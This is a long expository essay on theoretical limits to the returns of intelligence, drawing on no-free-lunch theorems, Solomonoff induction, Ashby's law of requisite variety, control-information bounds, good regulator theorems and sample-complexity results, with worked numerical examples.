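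Laplace's rule only counts frequencies, so it misses repeating patterns that a person would spot. Yudkowsky therefore ranks predictors by the range of structured environments they can cope with. A predictor that always gives heads a 73% chance is at the bottom, followed by Laplace's rule and then a human being. At the top is *Solomonoff induction*, which treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), the same kind of weighting that AIXI uses, and the probability of a sequence x is roughly

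M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over programs p whose output begins with x.

No computer can carry out the sum exactly, but it defines a predictor that can learn any pattern a short program could generate.

People are general in this looser sense. Yudkowsky notes that they can function on the Moon, where their ancestors never lived, because electrons there have the same charge as on Earth and past experience is still a guide. In a universe without such regularities, both people and a superintelligence would be helpless. This limit is real, but it doesn't distinguish people from machines in this universe.

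### Where the assumptions come from

Wolpert answers that anyone who favours short programs has simply assumed a particular distribution over problems, so it is no surprise that some methods then beat others. He proves another no-free-lunch theorem for the average over all possible distributions, so observing that the real distribution isn't uniform is not enough to answer him.

Experience cannot supply the missing assumption either. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day, the creatures are tested on one number, and only those that answer with the same number survive. The first three tests are 4, 8 and 11. If every possible function was equally common at the start, only one in 19 survivors passes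 a fourth test on a new number, the same proportion as without selection. Past problems cannot establish which assumptions will work on the next problem either, because that problem is itself an unseen example.

Ebtekar and colleagues think evolution escaped this trap because the starting population was never uniform. Molecules that arrange themselves into small computing machines produce simple functions more often than complicated ones. More generally, they recommend favouring predictors that are easy to reach from the information one already has, which they call q. They prove that, for any data x and any rival predictor with program p,

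penalty of Solomonoff induction given q − penalty of the rival ≤ I(p : x | q) + a constant

Here I(p : x | q) is the number of bits by which p shortens the description of x when q is already known. So a rival can do much better only if its program contains extra information about the data, such as next year's sports results.

This is a ceiling on prediction from given information, and it holds without any assumption about how likely different worlds are. But no computable predictor reaches it. For each one, there is another predictor of about the same speed that confidently predicts the opposite, and on some data the second outperforms the first by a margin that grows without limit. The result also doesn't show how far below the ceiling people are.

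Critics of the preference for short programs point out that, with a suitable programming language, almost any preference can be described as a preference for simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by putting every language the agent already knows into q. This determines which languages to use, but doesn't show that the choice will keep working. That problem matters less for the question of returns to intelligence than for philosophy, because people who argue that a superhuman planner would gain little also assume that the future will resemble the present.

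### How much advantage simplicity restores

If simple worlds are more likely than complicated ones, better methods should have an advantage, but its size is an open question. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) gave each function f a probability proportional to 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is its description complexity. They proved that some search methods then beat others whenever the search space is large enough. But they also proved that, for every method, the expected number of points it must check to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the size of the space.

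The functions responsible have a single 1 among 0s. With a million points, describing such a function takes little more than the position of the 1, or about 20 bits, whereas a typical function with two values takes about a million bits. These functions are therefore simple enough to have substantial weight in the average. But if the 1 is equally likely to be anywhere, every method needs about 500,000 looks on average to find it. So there are simple environments where nobody does well and ability makes no difference.

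The bound grows in proportion to the size of the search space, but Everitt and colleagues point out that its constant may be tiny, around 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for a search program 100 bits long. With that constant, the bound requires a search to check less than one point even in a space of 10³⁰ points. It therefore allows enormous differences between search methods.

Learning benefits more from simplicity, provided the examples are representative. Lattimore and Hutter describe a learner that always adopts the simplest rule consistent with its examples. Suppose it has to label the 16 strings of four binary digits, and each string's correct label is its first digit. If its training examples are the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest rule is that every label is 0, so the learner mislabels the other eight. If coin tosses decide which strings it sees and nothing else changes, it will probably find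 the correct rule.

### Structure in real data

Whether the world favours simple patterns is partly an empirical question. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measured how far they could compress the labels in real datasets. A neural network that predicts labels better than chance can be used to compress them, because one can store the network and the corrections to its mistakes instead of the labels themselves. Random labels would not compress, but the labels in two standard image collections and in most of the tabular datasets they tried compressed well.

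Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether a learner built for one kind of problem could handle another. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and online advertising, turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column, and trained image-recognition networks on the pictures. The networks still predicted well, even though their built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related was useless here. The researchers attribute almost all of this success to a general bias towards simple rules.

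Language models have a similar bias towards simple sequences. GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, assigned exponentially lower probabilities to sequences of numbers as their complexity rose, and the bias was stronger in larger versions. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters produced simple sequences more often than chance would.

This is good evidence that one learner can succeed in many fields, but the datasets are not a random sample of the world's problems, because people mostly collect and publish data where they expect to find a pattern. The experiments also compare real labels with random ones, so they show that the data has structure to exploit, but they don't measure how much of it current methods miss.

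### Ability relative to a class of environments

Wolpert and Macready's own account of why some methods work gives Chollet part of what he wanted. The probability that method A achieves a result φ after m looks is

P(φ | m, A) = Σ_f P(f) · P(φ | f, m, A)

P(f) describes the world, and the other factor describes the method. A method does well if it succeeds on the functions that are likely in the world, so no one can say how capable an agent is without specifying a class of environments.

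The formula does not determine how broad that class can be, and researchers draw opposite lessons from it. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025), a paper on automated algorithm design, takes the theorem as a reason to develop algorithms for one class of problems at a time. Goldblum and colleagues think the theorem should not affect such decisions, because real problems share enough structure for a single learner to handle many of them. The forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* asks whether a stronger theorem might show that it is very hard to build an intelligence that does well in most environments, rather than all. Such a theorem would be relevant to the dispute, but the no-free-lunch theorems don't imply one.

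The no-free-lunch theorems also don't set a ceiling on what ability can achieve once the environment has structure. Chollet has since argued his case without relying on them. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes him as calling intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and comparing its improvement to making a ball rounder, which eventually yields only marginal gains. There is a limit of this kind for a given class of environments and a given goal. On the four non-decreasing functions, an agent that searches for a 1 by checking the last point first has already reached the limit, but the best human chess players were well short of it in chess.

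## Requisite variety and the limits of sensing and acting

An agent with unlimited computing power and correct assumptions about its environment may still do badly because it sees too little or has too few ways to act. A captain who knows everything about ships still can't steer with a stuck rudder. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), found an exact limit of this kind. He called it the *law of requisite variety* and set it out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956).

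Ashby treated control as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance picks a row, the regulator (whatever does the controlling) sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Suppose a dial has six positions in a ring. A disturbance sets the pointer to one of them, and the regulator then leaves it there or moves it one or two places clockwise. Each cell shows where the pointer finishes.

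| Disturbance leaves pointer at | No move | One place | Two places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The regulator's goal is to make the pointer finish in the same position every time, but this is impossible. Each position appears once in each of the table's three columns, so it can be the outcome for at most three of the six rows. At least two outcomes must therefore occur under any of the 729 ways of assigning a response to each disturbance. The regulator can keep the number to two by moving the pointer to 3 from positions 1, 2 and 3, and to 6 from positions 4, 5 and 6.

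If no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances, a regulator with c responses to r disturbances cannot reduce the number of distinct outcomes below r/c. Ashby's table had nine disturbances and three responses, so at least three outcomes remained.

Now suppose that only position 3 is acceptable and that all six disturbances are equally likely. The next table shows how often the regulator succeeds as it gains more moves.

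| Moves available | Same move every time, or a random one | Best choice of move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 33% |
| 3 | 17% | 50% |
| 6 | 17% | 100% |
| 7 | 17% | 100% |

The number of moves available to a regulator sets a ceiling on its success rate, and its ability to choose among them determines how close it gets to that ceiling. A regulator with three moves cannot succeed more than 50% of the time, however well it chooses, because no move it has works for half the disturbances. With six moves it can always succeed, so a seventh, which turns the dial all the way round, adds nothing. Extra moves are also worthless to a regulator that chooses among them at random.

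### The same law in bits

Ashby also stated the law in terms of entropy, which is average uncertainty measured in bits. If n possibilities are equally likely, their entropy is log₂ n. The law becomes

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

For the dial with three moves, the right-hand side is 2.58 − 1.58 = 1 bit. The best regulator leaves that much uncertainty, the same as a fair coin flip, because the pointer finishes at 3 half the time and at 6 the other half.

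Like the simpler version, this one needs a condition on the table. For any given response, the outcome must be at least as uncertain as the disturbance. If D is the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome, the condition is H(E | R) ≥ H(D | R), and the proof takes one line:

H(D) ≤ H(R) + H(D | R) ≤ H(R) + H(E | R) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

The condition fails in one of Ashby's exercises. A butler expects one of three guests but does not know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler needs only gin and sherry to satisfy whoever arrives, because sherry suits both Mr A and Mr C. The sherry column therefore contains the outcome "satisfied" twice, so three guests do not require three responses.

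Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* allows for such cases by subtracting a further term, K, for *buffering*, which is the disturbance that the environment absorbs without any choice by the regulator. A tortoise's shell, for example, buffers the animal by reducing many different blows to little effect. Ashby contrasted it with a fencer without armour, who must meet each thrust with the right parry.

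Buffering matters a great deal when we apply the law to a large system. In another exercise, a general faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His signallers can send him 576,000 bits a day, and he can dictate 360,000 bits of orders. Even with complete intelligence, his orders could offset less than 4% of the enemy's variety, and a more brilliant general with the same staff would face the same limit. But this assumes that every bit of the enemy's movement matters. If most of it makes no difference to the battle, 360,000 bits may be plenty, and much of a general's skill lies in knowing which movements to ignore. (An enemy also differs from the weather in choosing its disturbances to be awkward.)

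The timing of information matters too. A mouse that sees a cat coming can reach its hole before the cat strikes, whereas a thermostat responds to a cold draught only after the temperature has started to fall. Ashby showed that a regulator of this kind cannot be perfect, because the steadier it keeps the temperature, the less information it receives about the draught. An agent that can predict the draught avoids this problem, so foresight may raise performance even when the sensors and responses stay the same.

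### What a sensor is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a related limit on how much sensing can help. They compare *open-loop* control, in which the controller acts without observing the system, with *closed-loop* control, in which its action may depend on what it observes. Let X be the state of the system, C the state of the controller, and ΔH the amount by which control reduces the system's entropy. Then

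ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

Here ΔH(open) is the largest entropy reduction that open-loop control can achieve, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between system and controller, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Each bit of information the controller gains about the system allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller acts without looking, the switch is still equally likely to be on or off afterwards. If it looks first and flips the switch only when it is on, the switch always ends up off, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. With a sensor that is right 90% of the time, the mutual information between the reading and the switch's state is 0.53 bits. The switch then ends up off 90% of the time,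 which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the reduction is again the most the bound allows.

If the controller also has a reset button that turns the switch off whatever its state, the sensor becomes useless, because the controller can remove the whole bit without looking. A better tool can therefore make knowledge of the state unnecessary.

The bound holds because the controller acts the same way whenever it gets the same reading. Among cases that share a reading, it therefore acts as if it had no sensor and can reduce entropy by at most ΔH(open). The readings themselves reduce uncertainty about the state by I(X; C) bits on average. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explains that ΔH(open) has to be the largest reduction possible from any starting distribution because each reading leaves the controller with a different distribution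 to work on.

Feedback is especially valuable in chaotic systems because it may let an agent control a system whose future it could never predict. If uncertainty about the state grows by a factor of 2^λ at each step, a controller needs at least λ bits of new information per step to hold the system in place. In the pinball calculation, uncertainty grew fivefold with each bounce, so a player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would need at least about 2.3 bits per bounce. Predicting a hundred bounces from the launch would require about 232 bits of precision at the start, which is physically impossible.

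The information a sensor provides also depends on how the agent uses it. Ashby imagined searching for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. Testing atoms individually is hopeless, because each answer is almost certain to be "no" and so carries hardly any information. Repeated halving, which needed 10 looks in the search among 1,023 points, would find the atom in just over four minutes at one question per second.

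The bound limits entropy, but low entropy is not the same as success. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control requires more than limiting entropy. For example, a switch that is always in the wrong position has zero entropy. The value of a bit also varies. It is well defined in some kinds of betting, but a six-digit combination, about 20 bits, opens a safe whether the contents are worth a little or a lot. A small advantage in information may therefore produce a large advantage in results.

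### Whether good control requires a model

A controller can share information with a system without understanding it. Conant and Ashby (1970) went much further in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claiming that any regulator that is as successful and simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, argued that Conant and Ashby's proof establishes far less than their paper's title states. Conant and Ashby define success as minimizing the entropy of the outcome. If a regulator's responses to the same state of the system sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state, and any randomness left in its responses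 serves no purpose. The proof shows only that the simplest of the best regulators always responds in the same way to the same state.

That is a weak notion of a model, because a device that copies its input to its output would count as one, however complicated the system. Conant and Ashby's proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state perfectly.

Wentworth's repaired theorem has four conditions:

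- The regulator makes the best possible decisions on the information it has.
- Information arrives in two stages, and the regulator has to remember what it needs from the first.
- Memory is costly, so it stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The second stage determines which of many decision problems it faces, and these are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different choices in at least one of them.

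Under these conditions, the regulator must store the equivalent of the probabilities it should assign to the system's possible states, given the first stage of information. For example, suppose a farmer hears a weather forecast in the morning, writes the shortest note that will be sufficient, and learns in the afternoon what decision to make. A "yes" or "no" is enough if the only possible decision is whether to cover the hay, but the note has to record the probability of rain if the farmer might be offered any bet on rain at any odds.

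The range of possible decisions makes the model necessary. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove that an observer can still always interpret a successful regulator as if it had one. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the original result to outcomes that depend partly on chance. None of this implies that an agent at the ceiling on a single task understands its environment well enough to do anything else.

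### Many goals and long horizons

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved a stronger result for agents that can pursue many goals. The environment has finitely many states, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The agent can see which state it is in, and can reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its *depth*, n, is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence. The agent must succeed at every goal of depth n or less at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. For example, if δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed at a goal 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

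Anyone who can watch such an agent choose can work out the environment's probabilities from its choices. Suppose an action produces a certain result with probability P. Offer the agent two ways to succeed over 100 attempts: get the result at most r times, or get it more than r times. When r is small, a good agent goes for the second option, and as r rises it switches to the first. If the switch comes at about 30, P must be about 0.3. The agent's policy therefore contains an estimate P̂, whose error satisfies

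|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this maximum error for P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1.

| Goal depth | Maximum error in the probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 |

Goals a hundred times deeper thus require a model about ten times as accurate. For almost perfect agents, the error must shrink faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n.

The theorem also implies a limit on planning. If nobody can learn a probability near 0.5 to within 0.05, no agent can meet the 10% standard on all goals deeper than about 220 sub-goals. Halving the error to 0.025 would raise that limit to about 890. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to generalise depends on how well it can learn the way the world works, and that where it cannot learn this in advance, it must learn as it acts, at the speed the environment allows.

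This ceiling is real but loose. It applies to competence at every goal up to a given depth, and an agent can carry out one very long plan while knowing little about anything the plan doesn't involve. The ceiling is also weak for rare events. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, the permitted error at depth 100 is about 0.005, five times the probability, so a highly competent agent might never have learned that the event can happen. An agent that pursues only immediate goals needs no model at all, and can act perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

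Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they cannot fully observe, provided δ is below one half. He also showed that, for agents that do not randomise, goals with only two alternatives are enough, and that the error then shrinks roughly as (log n)/n.

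The extension to hidden states is less powerful than it sounds. The goals refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve one without knowing it. In the proof, the best strategy is to choose between the two alternatives and then move at random until one of them comes about. Cifuentes notes that this works because the agent has unlimited time, and that the result might fail if speed mattered. Speed usually matters in business and war, so the result might not hold there.

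### When the table can change

Ashby's law and the Touchette-Lloyd bound support the first premise of the argument for a practical ceiling, but neither shows how close people already are to the limit. A chess beginner and a world chess champion see the same board and have the same legal moves, so counting the available responses does not distinguish them.

A better planner may also discover that a problem is easier than it looked. Ashby pointed out that the disturbances facing a large system often have less variety than they seem to, because they are related to one another. If the pointer on the six-position dial only ever lands on 1, 2 or 3, three moves are enough to bring it to 3 every time. A regulator that notices this can succeed at a task that others had judged impossible. The law still holds, because the others had overestimated the entropy of the disturbance. Ashby wrote that a regulator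 with fixed capacity can only hope to succeed by finding such a pattern.

Outside games, an agent's capacity to sense and act is seldom fixed. The agent can buy a sensor, build a tool, hire people or put up a wall. These steps change the table of disturbances and responses, and so raise the ceiling on useful intelligence. Ashby recognised that a regulator can gain scope and power, and that an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of disturbance can build a machine to deal with it.

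Ashby was more doubtful about how much one person could control. People commonly called Hitler's control over Germany total, but Ashby said the law implied that it amounted to "just 1 man-power". His own account of control suggests otherwise. If a regulator can hold an outcome at any chosen value, whoever chooses the value has complete control of the outcome. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees supplies only a few bits, and the thermostat corrects for every draught. A ruler with capable and obedient subordinates is in a similar position, as is an AI system with enough machines or human helpers. The few bits that either supplies do not limit how much it controls, as long as the helpers can deal with the disturbances.

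But helpers and tools take time and resources to acquire. An agent has to use the responses it already has to earn the money for a new sensor or persuade people to work for it, so its present ceiling limits how quickly it can reach a higher one.

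## How much data any learner needs

A new sensor helps an agent only after it has provided enough observations to learn from. A learner's *sample complexity* is the number of observations it needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. This number depends partly on the learner, but part of it is the same for all learners.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 50% or 51% of the time, and an agent must say which, with a 5% chance of error in each case. With a fixed number of flips, the best method is to count the heads and answer "51%" if their share exceeds about 50.5%. After n flips, the standard deviation of that share is 0.5/√n. An error rate of 5% requires the cut-off to lie 1.645 standard deviations from each of the two candidates, so

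0.005 = 1.645 × 0.5/√n, which gives n ≈ 27,000.

A superintelligence would need the same number of flips, because the sequence contains no relevant information beyond the count of heads. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between the two probabilities. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 270 flips, and telling 50% from 50.1% takes about 2.7 million.

An agent that may stop early can use a test devised by the statistician Abraham Wald, which updates the evidence after each flip and stops once the evidence is strong enough. It needs about 13,000 flips on average, half as many as an agent that can't stop early. No test with the same error rates has a lower average, so greater ability would not reduce the number further.

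### Learning a rule from examples

Most learners choose among many possible rules. In the standard theory, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, the agent receives random examples with correct labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must find a rule that mislabels at most a share ε of future examples. The true rule belongs to a known class. The *VC dimension*, d, measures how flexible that class is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line, which label everything above some value "yes", have d = 1. Linear rules with 1,000 inputs have d = 1,001.

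Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, combines two older results into a lower bound for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100:

number of examples ≥ the larger of (d − 1)/(32ε) and ((1 − ε)/ε) · ln(1/δ)

For linear rules with 1,000 inputs, 1% error and 99% confidence, the two terms are 3,125 and 456. No learner can guarantee that performance with fewer than 3,125 examples.

Hanneke devised a learner that needs only a constant multiple of this bound. Earlier researchers had shown that any learner that picks a rule consistent with all its examples needs at most about ln(1/ε) times the bound, ignoring constants. At 1% error, that factor is 4.6. So if two learners start from the same class of rules and both fit their examples, the amounts of data they need can't differ very much. These are worst-case guarantees, though, and a particular task may need far less data.

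Learning takes more examples when no rule in the class is fully correct. To get within ε of the best rule's error rate, a learner may then need on the order of d/ε² examples, the same inverse square as for the coin. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, studied an intermediate case, where each point has one fixed label but no rule in the class gets them all right. When any two rules disagree on at most k points, the best earlier method needs about k/ε examples. Their method memorises the examples as well as choosing the rule that fits them best, and it needs about k^(1/3)/ε when d is small, ignoring logarithmic factors. With k = 1,000, that is about a hundredth as many examples. They also proved that for some classes no further reduction of this size is possible.

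### Learning what actions do

An agent that acts must also learn the consequences of its actions. Azar, Munos and Kappen proved in 2013 that finding a nearly optimal policy takes, in the worst case, on the order of

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

observations, times a logarithmic factor. Each observation records what one action did in one state. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions available in each, and ε is the permitted shortfall in expected total reward, where each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ gives a reward t steps ahead a weight of γᵗ, so the agent in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead.

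With 100 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.9, the agent looks about 10 steps ahead and can earn a total reward of at most 10. If we allow a shortfall of 0.1, or 1% of that maximum, the agent needs about 100 million observations, or 100,000 for each pair of state and action. If γ rises to 0.99, the agent looks about 100 steps ahead, and the same shortfall of 0.1 requires 100 billion observations. But the maximum reward is now 100, and a shortfall of 1% of that requires only a billion. A tenfold longer horizon therefore multiplies the data requirement by 1,000 if the allowed shortfall stays fixed, or by 10 if it grows in proportion to the maximum reward.

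The bound assumes that the agent can try any action in any state at any time, which makes learning easier than it is in real life. It also assumes that the agent learns nothing about other pairs from experience with one, which usually makes learning harder than in real life. If the agent knew that the 1,000 pairs behaved in only 20 different ways, it could pool its observations and would need only about 2 million. Finding such similarities is a large part of ability in practice, as when chess players apply what they learned from one position to others like it.

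### How much an ideal predictor can lose

All these bounds take the class of possible environments as given. Solomonoff induction makes almost no such restriction, yet its total error is still limited. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives Solomonoff's result for sequences of bits. At each step, take the difference between the predicted probability of the next bit and its true probability in the environment μ, and square it. Summed over an endless future,

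expected total squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

apart from a constant that depends on the programming language. If the shortest description of the environment is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 347. The predictor can therefore expect to be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 35,000 occasions, ever. In a deterministic world, the errors have a finite total even without squaring. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) puts that limit at K · ln 2, or about 693 here.

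Someone who knew the environment's rules from the start could thus gain only a limited lead over this ideal learner, and the limit is lower in a simpler environment. When chance is involved, the limit rises with the number of errors the informed predictor makes, but more slowly than that number. Hutter showed this for predictors that guess each bit with the probability they assign to it. If a fully informed predictor makes E errors, Solomonoff's makes at most H + √(2EH) more, where H is about K · ln 2. In the 1,000-bit environment, that is at most 12% more when E is 100,000 and 1.2% more when E is 10 million.

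The result limits how far anyone can get ahead of an ideal learner, but people can still fall behind one without limit. A person stops falling behind once they work out the rules, but may otherwise fall behind forever, as a frequency counter does on the repeating sequence heads, tails, tails.

Real systems only approximate the ideal, and a small shortfall can greatly weaken the guarantee. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, considered a predictor whose expected loss in training is within η bits of the best possible. Averaged over environments in the same proportions as in training, its extra squared error is of order η. In a single rare environment, the extra error can be of order η · 2^K, or about a million when η = 0.001 and K = 30.

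Their proof uses a predictor that is flawless except after one unusual opening, when it guesses at random for a long time. This flaw barely affects the predictor's average score in training, where the opening hardly ever occurs, but in one environment the opening occurs every time. Two systems with nearly equal average scores may therefore perform very differently in unfamiliar conditions, and a return curve that has flattened on average may still be steep in those conditions.

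### Choosing which data to collect

Ability has a much larger effect when the agent can choose its own data. Suppose a material cracks above some temperature, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and an engineer wants to find that threshold to within 0.001. Testing at random temperatures takes on the order of 1,000 tests, because only the nearest test on each side of the threshold helps locate it. An engineer who always tests the middle of the remaining range needs about 10.

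*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the general rates for this problem as 1/ε labels if they are random and log(1/ε) if the learner chooses them. By the formula in *Activized Learning* (2011), log₂(m) + 1 chosen labels can match m random ones, so 21 chosen labels can match a million random ones. A learner that chooses its data still needs a minimum number of labels, because a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit. *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2022) puts that minimum at around log(1/ε) for most nontrivial classes of rules.

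Noise raises that minimum. If each test gives the right answer 90% of the time, it provides at most 0.53 bits, and the engineer needs at least 19 tests. If each test is right 51% of the time, it provides about 0.0003 bits, and the minimum is about 35,000 tests. *Interactive Machine Learning* notes that exponential savings usually require a fairly simple class of rules and favourable noise.

The savings can also disappear without noise. Suppose the material cracks only within a band of temperatures 0.001 wide. Almost every test comes back "no crack", and halving the range doesn't help until a test hits the band, which may take about 1,000 attempts. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) studies learners that can also propose a rule and ask for a counterexample. An engineer who asks a colleague for a counterexample to "it never cracks" immediately gets a temperature inside the band,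 and can then find the band's edges by halving.

Choosing which questions to ask also takes computation. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) presents a method that needs at most on the order of log N times as many questions as the best possible strategy, where N is the number of candidate rules. Improving on that factor is NP-hard in general. For a million rules, the natural logarithm is about 14, so an agent with far more computing power might need much less data on some problems. But the factor is a worst case, and it disappears for simple thresholds.

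### Prior knowledge and simulation

Prior knowledge can replace data. If the coin does favour heads, and an agent already has good reason to put the odds of that at 10 to 1, its prior knowledge is worth about 11,500 flips. In the linear example, knowing which 10 of the 1,000 inputs matter reduces the lower bound from 3,125 examples to 456, at which point the 99% confidence requirement sets the bound. Prior knowledge of where the cracking threshold lies helps less. If the engineer already knows it is between 0.4 and 0.5, halving takes 7 tests instead of 10, and random tests over the whole scale are nearly as wasteful as before.

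Someone first had to collect the data behind this knowledge. *Limits to Learning*, a forum essay, argues that people owe their achievements mainly to accumulated culture, and concludes that data set a fundamental limit to any intelligence. One of its examples is that generations of Romans, no less intelligent than us, never came up with the Hindu-Arabic numerals. This shows how much people depend on inherited ideas, but inventing a number system requires no new observations, so the Romans' failure could be explained by a shortage of ability as well as by a shortage of data. The essay also acknowledges that larger neural networks learn more from the same data, so ability can partly make up for scarce data.

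*Limits to Learning* attributes AlphaGo Zero's rapid rise at Go to the virtually unlimited data the program got from playing itself, and notes that there is no such supply of data about the real world. Simulation can turn computing power into data when the rules are known exactly, as they are in Go, but it cannot reveal a fact about the world that its builders left out. If a real coin lands heads 51% of the time and the simulated one 50.5%, a billion simulated flips will still give an estimate very close to 50.5%.

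Many problems fall between these two. Engineers know the laws that govern airflow well enough to reject most bad wing designs by computer and test only the promising ones. Genewein and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI. They expect a shortage of high-quality text later this decade, which developers might overcome by training systems on data the systems generate themselves, both in simulation and in the real world.

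### What more data cannot settle

Solomonoff's guarantee assumes that the predictor sees each outcome after predicting it, but often the predictor never sees the outcome. Econometricians call this an *identification problem* because a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Dominitz and Manski (2025) examine it in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*.

Suppose a share r of people answer a survey, and a share p of those say yes. The people who did not answer might all have said no or all have said yes, so the true share of yes lies between

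p · r and p · r + (1 − r).

The width of this interval is 1 − r, the share of people who did not answer. In a May 2024 poll that Dominitz and Manski analyse, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached responded. Without further assumptions, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. A poll ten times larger with the same response rate would leave this interval unchanged.

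Only an assumption or a different kind of data can narrow the interval. Pollsters usually assume that, after adjusting for characteristics such as age, people who don't respond resemble those who do. This reduces the interval to a single number. Dominitz and Manski find that assumption hard to believe and prefer weaker ones. If we assume only that support among people who don't respond is within five percentage points of support among those who do, the interval runs from 49.5% to 59.3%. That is far more informative, but it still doesn't establish that Trump had majority support.

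The same problem affects every comparison of treatments, because nobody can observe how a patient would have done on the treatment they did not get. If half of all patients take a drug and 60% of those patients recover, the recovery rate with everyone on the drug could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Those who take it may be healthier to begin with. Random assignment solves this because it gives good reason to believe that the two halves are alike. Real trials fall short of this ideal when patients drop out or ignore their assigned treatment.

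These intervals hold for any reasoner with the same data and assumptions. Dominitz and Manski also doubt that AI of the current type will surpass people at finding credible assumptions. Their evidence is that published machine-learning research mostly treats missing data as if they were missing at random. This is a fair criticism of the research but weak evidence about what AI systems could do, since a system that has learned econometrics need not repeat its builders' habits. Dominitz and Manski allow that some future AI may find an approach nobody can now imagine.

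A more capable agent can also avoid the problem by acting. It might randomise a treatment, track down a sample of the people who didn't respond, or find a decision that works well across the whole interval. If an older drug is known to cure 25% of patients, a new one that cures between 30% and 80% is the better choice whatever the exact figure. But sometimes no such action is available. Climate scientists have only one climate history to learn from, and several models fit it reasonably well.

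### A model of discovery by testing

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, tries to calculate how much intelligence speeds up discovery when every idea needs a test. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates an agent that works through a pool of hypotheses, only some of which improve its technology. Each test covers one hypothesis and takes a fixed time. Some hypotheses become available only after the agent has confirmed others, just as Archimedes could not have arrived at relativity without the mathematics and measurements that came later.

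Intelligence is a single number, β. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the pool is productive, the chance of picking a productive one is β + (1 − β)r. The stronger agent's speed-up over the weaker one is therefore

M = [β_high + (1 − β_high) r] / [β_low + (1 − β_low) r]

Luuk sets β at 0.9 for a superintelligent agent and 0.1 for a regular one. The speed-up is 1.7 if half the hypotheses are productive and 6.2 if 5% are. As the productive share, r, approaches zero, the speed-up approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, which it can never exceed.

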